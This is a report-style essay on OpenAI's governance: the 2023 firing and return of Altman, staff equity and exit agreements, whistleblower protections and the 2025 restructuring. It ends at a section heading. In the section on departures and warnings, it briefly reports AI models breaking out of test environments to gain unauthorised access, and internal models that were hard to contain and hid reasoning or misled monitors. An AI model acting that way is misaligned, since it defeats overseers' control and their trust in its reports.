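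Early on Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. Nadella also offered to hire every OpenAI employee. In a letter that soon circulated at OpenAI, employees threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and resigned. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon (Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023)). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer).

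Sutskever also signed. He wrote publicly, "I never intended to harm OpenAI," and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. After he changed sides, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were left opposing nearly all of the company's employees.

Many of those employees were weeks away from a chance to sell some of their shares to outside investors in a tender offer. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported on the Saturday, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, that the sale had been in its final stages and might have closed the next month, but that Altman's dismissal had put it in doubt.

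Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman rejoined the company. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that plans for the share sale resumed almost immediately.

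### What the participants agree on, and what they dispute

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

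OpenAI never published the full report, and the committee that commissioned it consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. He also confirmed the main procedural criticisms, calling the process "rushed" and blaming the directors' inexperience in board matters. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

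Both sides accept that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman, that they no longer trusted him, and that they handled the dismissal badly. They disagree about whether he deserved the distrust. McCauley testified that he resisted oversight and that his behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events". "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Toner also described a pattern of problems with honesty and candour rather than a single decisive act. Murati had joined the effort to bring Altman back, but she testified in 2026 that he had told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

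Altman denied lying to the board. He testified that miscommunication and a breakdown in trust led to his dismissal, according to Piedmont Exedra. He said he was angry and hurt and at first did not want to return, but became "willing to run back into the burning building to try to save it". One of his conditions for returning was that the old board leave. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes (Quartz (2026)).

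Each witness had something at stake. Sutskever, for example, still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted the directors to look careless. The judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, but those claims concerned the charity's money and purpose, so the outcome did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors. The strongest evidence that he had is the agreement among four people with different interests. Two outside directors, chief scientist Sutskever and chief technology officer Murati all described a similar pattern, and two of the four had helped Altman return. Their accounts are not fully independent, however, because much of what Sutskever passed on to the directors came from Murati.

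It is harder to determine whether safety was the cause. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, or the pace of development. The directors did not name a dangerous model in their public statements, and no testimony supports the popular story that they had discovered an alarming breakthrough.

Some of the distrust concerned how OpenAI checked its models. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release (Futurism's *Under Oath*). Sutskever had described this episode in his memo, naming the model as GPT-4 Turbo. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Schizer said at the trial that if the accusation was true, a board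 could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

The board's Sunday statement suggests how the accounts fit together. It said that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company as it was "mandated to do". The directors depended on the chief executive for information, so they could not oversee safety unless he was honest with them. McCauley said they doubted whether the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes were "going to get a lot higher". On this reading, WilmerHale was right that no unsafe product led to the dismissal, but the directors could still believe they were protecting the safety mission.

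When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever, she pursued an explanation less flattering to the directors. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that, as Sutskever recalled, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and Sutskever at one point supported the idea. Without her, Altman's critics would have had three of the five votes, and would have lost their majority if one of them had changed sides. The directors may therefore have hurried partly because they feared losing their majority, though they could also have had good reasons to distrust Altman.

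### Did the board have practical power?

The directors' legal power worked as its designers intended. Altman lost his job on the day of the vote, and neither investors nor employees could remove the directors who had dismissed him. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could have refused to resign and stayed on the board indefinitely, but the charity's company would have lost its managers, nearly all its staff and probably its next round of investment.

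The directors' ability to inflict enormous damage on OpenAI gave them practical power and something to bargain with. D'Angelo kept his board seat, Altman did not regain his until March 2024, and Altman had to accept an outside investigation. But the directors could not remove Altman and keep the company, because within three days they had neither executives willing to run it nor employees willing to stay.

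Poor preparation accounts for much of this. The directors chose an interim chief executive who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, but they had not secured her support for using it to remove him. They gave staff and investors one sentence about his candour and no examples. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, describes directors who came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. McCauley recalled hearing that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

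The directors had some reason for secrecy before the vote. They believed that Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he heard about the discussions, and every interview or call to Microsoft would have raised the risk of a leak. Those reasons no longer applied once Altman knew, but the directors still did not publish a fuller account. It is uncertain whether one would have helped, because the memo relied so heavily on second-hand reports that Altman's supporters could have challenged much of it.

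The pending share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. A collapse of the company would have made their shares nearly worthless, and even a delay would have cost those who planned to sell. Sutskever complicates this explanation because he had spent a year building the case for removal, yet held about $4 billion in vested shares when the board dismissed Altman, according to evidence reported by Techyes (2026). He testified that he was not concerned about his equity that weekend. One man's behaviour is weak evidence about 770 people, but it shows that a large stake did not necessarily determine a person's position.

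Some employees were loyal to Altman, but the letter's 747 signatures made that loyalty look universal when people could have signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later told the jury she signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety (reported by Sarkariforms, a news site). Once 500 colleagues had threatened to leave, an employee who wanted OpenAI to survive had good reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman. Few employees have publicly explained their decisions, and for some years exit agreements discouraged those who left from criticising the company, so it is unknown how much money, loyalty and fear each contributed.

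Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave credible. Without it, hundreds of people would have had to find new jobs separately or trust Altman to raise money for a new company. Microsoft could employ them together, had the computers they needed, and already held rights to OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had imploded, "It all just doesn’t disappear". The board could not threaten to withhold anything Microsoft needed.

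Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also helped to fill seats on a nonprofit board that OpenAI had designed to be independent of investors. Lawyers showed the jury texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible new directors. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes a description of Microsoft as "instrumental" in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board, and an OpenAI lawyer's reply that Microsoft was simply a partner. Campbell told the jury she was concerned that the replacements for the directors who resigned on Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience", Piedmont Exedra reported.

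A second large investor might not have saved the board. Nadella said he made the offer partly to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. Skilled AI researchers had other places to go, and an investor competing with Microsoft would probably also have wanted Altman back. Dependence on Microsoft made the board's defeat quick, but the directors would have been vulnerable at any organization whose staff could leave together.

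Of the four explanations, the board's poor preparation is the strongest, because the directors could have foreseen the other three. They knew that Microsoft funded the company, that employees owned shares and were about to sell some, and that Altman was popular. To dismiss him weeks before a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, the board needed a successor whom the executives would support and an explanation that could withstand scrutiny. Better preparation might still have failed, since it would not have changed employees' financial stake or Microsoft's position.

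The changes OpenAI announced in March 2024 dealt mainly with procedure and the flow of information. It adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and created a board committee on mission and strategy. It also added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The new directors had run or advised much larger organisations than most of their predecessors. A hotline might have brought Murati's complaints to the old board sooner, but the changes gave the directors no technical staff of their own and left employees' wealth tied to the company's growth.

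## Staff shares, exit agreements and dissent

The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in November 2023 held much of their wealth in its shares, which gave them a reason to support the company's growth. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used those shares to discourage staff from criticising it after they left. Since then, employees, legislators and AI companies have tried to make it safer for staff to raise concerns.

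### How pay tied staff to OpenAI's growth

Before its restructuring, OpenAI granted its staff "profit participation units" instead of ordinary stock. Victor and Woo describe these in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* as essentially rights to future profits. Employees earned the units gradually by staying at the company, a process called vesting. For a time, OpenAI capped each unit at ten times its original value, so a $2 million grant could bring in at most $20 million.

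OpenAI was losing money, so in practice a unit was worth whatever an investor would pay for it, which depended on the company's latest valuation. Staff could not sell units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer. OpenAI decided when to hold one and who could take part. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 OpenAI let about 400 current and former employees sell the Japanese investor SoftBank up to $1.6 billion of stock they had received more than two years earlier, at $210 a share.

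Later sales were much larger. According to Negi's *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*, more than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each. Roughly 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that in 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from staff at a valuation of $852 billion. That valuation was about ten times the one in the sale that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt.

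An employee with this much at stake loses money if a postponed model or a public warning lowers the next valuation. Tender offers make employees less dependent on that valuation, because someone who has sold $30 million of stock can afford to resign or offend the company. But many people still have most of their wealth in the company's stock. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune in July 2026 that his vested shares were a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he worried about what would happen to them.

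Some staff keep their shares even when they can sell them. Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* cites reports that Anthropic employees offered fewer shares than buyers wanted in an April 2026 sale. They may have expected the price to rise, though some Anthropic staff have pledged shares to charity.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and telling them they could lose their vested units if they refused. Under the exit letter and release that OpenAI used that year, departing employees had 60 days to sign the release "in order to retain such Units". Anyone who signed gave up most legal claims against the company and agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm its reputation. The promise had no end date and could be broken even by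 a true statement.

Signers also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyers, accountants, tax advisers and immediate families. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the units and recover its legal fees. In exchange, signers received only the right to keep pay they had already earned.

Suppose a researcher resigns with $400,000 in savings and 10,000 vested units, which investors would buy for $200 each. Her units are worth $2 million, five-sixths of everything she owns. If she refuses to sign the exit agreement and OpenAI carries out its threat, she is left with $400,000. If the unit price later triples, refusing will have cost her $6 million. If she signs and then criticises the company two years later, OpenAI can demand the units back, whatever they are worth by then.

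OpenAI could also put pressure on departing employees without cancelling their units. It told one former employee who had declined to sign an exit agreement that he would be unable to join future tender offers. Someone excluded in this way still owns the units but may be unable to sell them for years. OpenAI gave at least two people only seven days to sign, which left them little time to find a lawyer.

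Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, refused to sign its exit agreement. This put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He estimated that this was about 85% of his family's net worth. He kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from disclosing its secrets. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that tracked former staff, counted seven people who had publicly reported that the exit agreement's terms did not bind them. Some of them had never received the agreement.

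Altman apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". According to Gizmodo, documents leaked a few days later showed that he and other executives had signed papers containing the threat. Altman had signed the 2023 founding documents of the company that held employees' units, which a chief executive could do without studying every clause. It is harder to believe that Jason Kwon, the general counsel, did not know, because he signed a short exit letter that stated the demand in one sentence. Kwon said that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

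Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), and removed the clause from its standard paperwork. People whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them remained bound. OpenAI did not promise at the time to give up its control over who could sell in a tender offer, but it included former employees in the 2024 and 2025 sales.

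That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for talking to regulators and made them waive rewards for doing so (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). The 2024 release supports only the second claim. It expressly allowed departing staff to give information to government agencies, but made them give up any money they might recover as a result. The complaint also covered other agreements, which may have been stricter.

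### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms. In the summer of 2024 one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had put them in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity. It had since decided that their routine use conflicted with its mission, and had begun removing them on 1 June. Anyone who had signed an agreement with these terms was free to say so.

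Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months there, confirmed that he had signed such an agreement and promised to keep it secret. He received a cash payment in return and had no equity to lose. He wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning the money down. Anthropic released him when he asked.

McCandlish's wording suggested that earlier agreements had been unclear about secrecy. Replies disputed this, and one former employee described an explicit ban on mentioning that the agreement existed. McCandlish then clarified that everyone who had signed could now say so, but that Anthropic would still honour its remaining obligations, including agreements that bound both sides.

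Anthropic's exit terms were less coercive than OpenAI's because departing employees who refused them gave up new money, while those who refused OpenAI's risked losing savings. Because both companies kept their terms secret, outsiders could not tell whether former employees who said nothing critical were content or had signed away the right to complain.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They wrote that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable until governments supervised them effectively.

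The letter's signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk and stop using vested pay to punish it. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected, and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The letter had no legal force, so companies could ignore it without penalty.

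All four signatories then working at OpenAI stayed anonymous, which shows how exposed employees felt. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company who gave his name.

California turned some of these requests into law with SB 53, an AI safety act signed in September 2025. Its whistleblower section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

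Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports and responses with their directors every quarter. OpenAI's directors received no regular reports of this kind in 2023.

California's SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophic risk only when they come from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The warning must concern a single incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that people can seldom calculate in advance how much harm a new kind of risk will cause. It also notes that the attorney general has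 no clear mandate to act on a warning if nobody has broken the law, and that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. Employees can still sue for damages.

Employees in any job are protected if they report a violation of the law, and under SB 53 it is a violation for large developers to mislead the public about how they manage catastrophic risks. Contractors don't have this protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California Assembly analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises such late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The protections also don't cover someone who goes to a journalist.

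The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the Assembly's analysis.

Six US senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even one that is not catastrophic and involves no illegal conduct. In June 2026, two of the senators proposed nearly the same protections, including for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging it to act.

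OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader than California's rules in some respects. It covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can report anonymously, and may go to a government agency without telling the company first. OpenAI bars current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

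Under the policy, OpenAI's compliance team reviews safety concerns with help from subject experts. It may pass a concern to senior management or to the Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the appropriate people are already making the decision. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, had criticised an earlier version of the policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of the nonprofit's 13 recommendations. It also found that the policy still had no right of appeal, no direct route to the committee for someone who disagreed with the outcome, and no clear way to enforce the ban on retaliation in court. An employee worried about a decision by senior management therefore depends on the compliance team to take the concern to the committee.

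Anthropic has published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from more capable models. In an initial review, AIWI could not tell how the reporting policy fitted with Anthropic's other policies or how far it covered contractors. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies.

Even under a good policy, employees can struggle to prove that they were dismissed for raising concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Koch, who co-wrote the article, argues that such a case discourages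 other employees from speaking up. He leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative and so has a cause to promote, but his point holds whichever account is true.

### Departures and public warnings

Many OpenAI staff who worried about safety left. In May 2024 the company broke up its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by that August (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its mission alignment team, created to help ensure that AGI benefits everyone (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026).

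Members of a closed team can continue its work elsewhere in the company. But closing the team separates people who could have raised an objection together, and leaves them without a manager whose main job is to argue their case.

Dissent became more public in 2026. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both paused some of their tests, Fortune (2026) reported. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment research lead, publicly agreed with him (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). According to Fortune, another researcher, Sam Marks, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned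 they are", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* explains that Coxon feared competition would eventually push even a careful company into taking greater risks. He did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners. Hubinger was able to say under his own name, while still employed, what OpenAI's staff had said anonymously in 2024. This is a real change, but a limited test of how much dissent Anthropic tolerates, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling for slower development.

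*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) appeared on 24 November, five days after Anthropic's stock market listing. It reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and those who knew the models best feared that executives would put profit first.

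OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. The report does not establish what share of employees hold these views, since its sources were anonymous and people with strong concerns are more likely to speak to a reporter. It does not quote either company denying that its staff are worried.

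### A check on management or a force for growth

Staff pressure has twice helped to reverse OpenAI's decisions quickly. In 2023 it helped undo Altman's dismissal, and in 2024 employees' anger and press coverage led the company to withdraw its exit terms within a week. Both outcomes also protected the value of employees' shares. Cases in which staff pressure stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from releasing a model are harder to find, and stopping a release would usually have cost employees money.

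Money is only part of the reason staff can act together more easily over shares than over safety. A threat to shares affects nearly everyone at a company in the same way, but colleagues disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, which is a technical judgment, and only some of them see the evidence. In *Openness on OpenAI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the people he had met at OpenAI as earnest about getting AI right for humankind, but thought it fair to ask "whether even good intentions can survive bad incentives".

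Employees who object alone usually leave. Their warnings inform the public, but each departure removes someone who might have objected to the next decision, and the company can hire a less worried replacement. So far, staff have been better at alerting outsiders to danger than at restraining management, and when they have acted as a group, they have mostly favoured the company's growth.

Employees' warnings will matter more if companies keep their strongest models for internal use, as some of Mills's interviewees suggest they will. Customers and most independent researchers could not then examine them. Before passing SB 53, California's legislators dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that developers use internally. Companies now send summaries to a state office in confidence. An employee who thought a summary was misleading could report it to the attorney general,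 but would risk breaching a confidentiality agreement by showing the public why it was misleading.

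## The 2025 restructuring of OpenAI

In December 2024, OpenAI's board proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but it dropped that plan in May 2025. In the restructuring completed that October, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors but exchanged its claim to all profits above the cap on investors' returns for about a quarter of the company's shares.

### How the plan changed

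OpenAI argued that its structure could not attract enough money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take roughly $10 billion. By 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors willing to supply money on that scale wanted ordinary shares. It also faced financial pressure because investors had provided $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured (Gioino, 2026).

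Under the December plan, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own some of the corporation's shares but have no more say over it than any other minority shareholder. It would also hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

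Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the business could leave the business free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Not For Private Gain, whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, published an open letter against the plan in April 2025, and a coalition of California nonprofits campaigned against it separately. Musk had already asked a federal court to block the conversion, and Delaware's attorney general had been reviewing it since October 2024.

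On 5 May 2025 the board announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In a letter to staff published with the announcement, Altman said OpenAI would still abolish the profit cap. He argued that the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but did not in "a world of many great AGI companies". This explanation is incomplete, because investors would have little reason to want the cap removed if competition were certain to keep profits below it. They may have disliked the cap's complexity, but they may also have thought that profits could exceed it.

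Critics pointed out that control by a charity did not determine which goals the company's directors had to pursue. The old company's operating agreement had put its duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain that month objected that directors of a public benefit corporation would have no duty to put the mission before investors. A few days later, OpenAI (2025) responded to a separate petition in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, saying that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to.

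The negotiations lasted until October. Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal independently, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. OpenAI signed its agreement with California on 27 October and closed the deal the next day. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

### What the charity gave up and what it received

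The restructuring gave the Foundation a 26% stake in OpenAI Group and Microsoft roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from its OpenAI Class N stock and does not depend on the 26% stake. Gioino's article describes the Foundation as having given up 74% of its control, but that figure is the share of the stock that others own.

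Before the deal, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity. It also had the right to all profit left after investors and employees reached their caps. Whether the deal favoured the nonprofit depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes and on the total of those caps, which OpenAI has never disclosed.

Suppose that the caps of all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. Until they had received that much, the charity would have collected 2% of whatever the company paid out, and afterwards it would have collected everything. Suppose also that the company pays out the same total under either structure and issues no new shares. Leaving aside taxes, timing and the Foundation's warrant, the charity would receive:

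| Total the company pays out | Charity's share under the old cap | Charity's share at a fixed 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the charity gains if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion and loses if it pays out more. The break-even point is the total of the caps, which is undisclosed, divided by 0.74. If the caps totaled $5 trillion, the charity would gain at any payout up to about $6.8 trillion. If they totaled less than $370 billion, it would already have lost at the $500 billion valuation OpenAI used in October 2025.

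A small chance of enormous profits can also outweigh a large chance of modest ones. If the company in the example had a 90% chance of paying out $500 billion and a 10% chance of paying out $10 trillion, the old arrangement would be worth $909 billion to the charity on average and the new one $377 billion. The charity would have a 90% chance of doing better with 26%, but it would still have sold its claim for less than it was worth. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* argues along these lines that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the shares.

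OpenAI's defenders can argue that the company might have earned less under the old structure. If investors had refused to pay for computing power while the cap remained, OpenAI might never have made profits above it, and a 26% stake in a large company could be worth more than a claim to nearly all of those profits. The timing also favours the new arrangement, because a charity can sell shares or borrow against them now, whereas profits above the cap might have arrived in decades or not at all. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the nonprofit now had a way to obtain large resources "before AGI arrives". Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI.

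The Foundation's 26% stake can also shrink if the company sells new shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI used for its share buyback that year, 26% would have been worth more than $220 billion, so the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen a little.

OpenAI gave the Foundation a warrant, which is a right to obtain shares later at a set price, as some protection against having sold too cheaply. The warrant entitles the Foundation to more stock if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the amount of stock increases with the price beyond that point. A tenfold rise requires growth of just under 17% a year and would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but has not published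 the number of shares.

In the example above, the warrant gives the Foundation nothing for outcomes between $1.35 trillion and about $5 trillion, where it is already worse off than under the cap. At a payout of $4 trillion, the Foundation would receive about $1 trillion instead of $3 trillion. At $10 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share from 26% to 90% to match the old arrangement. Not For Private Gain also objects that a reward for fast growth could make the Foundation reluctant to delay a dangerous model. The 26% stake creates the same temptation, but the warrant strengthens it as the share price approaches the target.

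### The restructuring agreements

OpenAI made its commitments in a memorandum with California and in a statement of no objection from Delaware. The two largely overlap.

As long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, its board alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The board can also remove them, as can the stockholders by a two-thirds vote. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board may give up the Class N stock. Directors who sit on both boards could therefore vote to end the control they are supposed to exercise, though they would have to justify this as serving the mission.

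The company needs the Foundation's written consent before it changes its public mission or its governance guidelines, agrees to sell the business, or issues more Class N stock. It also needs that consent to create other stock that votes on directors, except certain shares used to pay for acquisitions, or to rewrite its founding documents in ways that particularly harm the Foundation's rights.

On most matters, such as pricing, OpenAI Group's directors balance profit against other interests, as in any public benefit corporation. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission. A director deciding whether to postpone a model for more safety tests, for example, is supposed to ignore what the delay would cost shareholders. This rule is the strongest legal protection in the deal, but OpenAI also holds that commercial success advances the mission, partly because it makes the Foundation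 richer. A director who wanted to release the model could therefore count lost revenue as harm to the mission and claim to have followed the rule.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which holds the Foundation's approval right over safety decisions. He cannot sit on the company's board. Neither agreement bars the committee's other members from doing so, and when the deal closed, every other Foundation director was also a company director. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board, which could still leave six of the eight on both boards.

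Those people must take yearly training on their separate duties, taught by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not managers or employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who qualifies.

California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in the Foundation's Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Notice is weaker than a veto, because an attorney general who objects still has to go to court, but it prevents the boards from presenting the state with a finished deal. The attorney general may hire experts to examine such a transaction at the Foundation's expense.

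Senior company managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. But the memorandum does not specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI could meet this requirement by describing popular products.

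California can enforce the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written agreement. Bonta also decided not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told his office was accurate. If OpenAI turned out to have withheld something important, he could argue that the condition had failed and challenge the deal itself.

### Terms that outsiders cannot check

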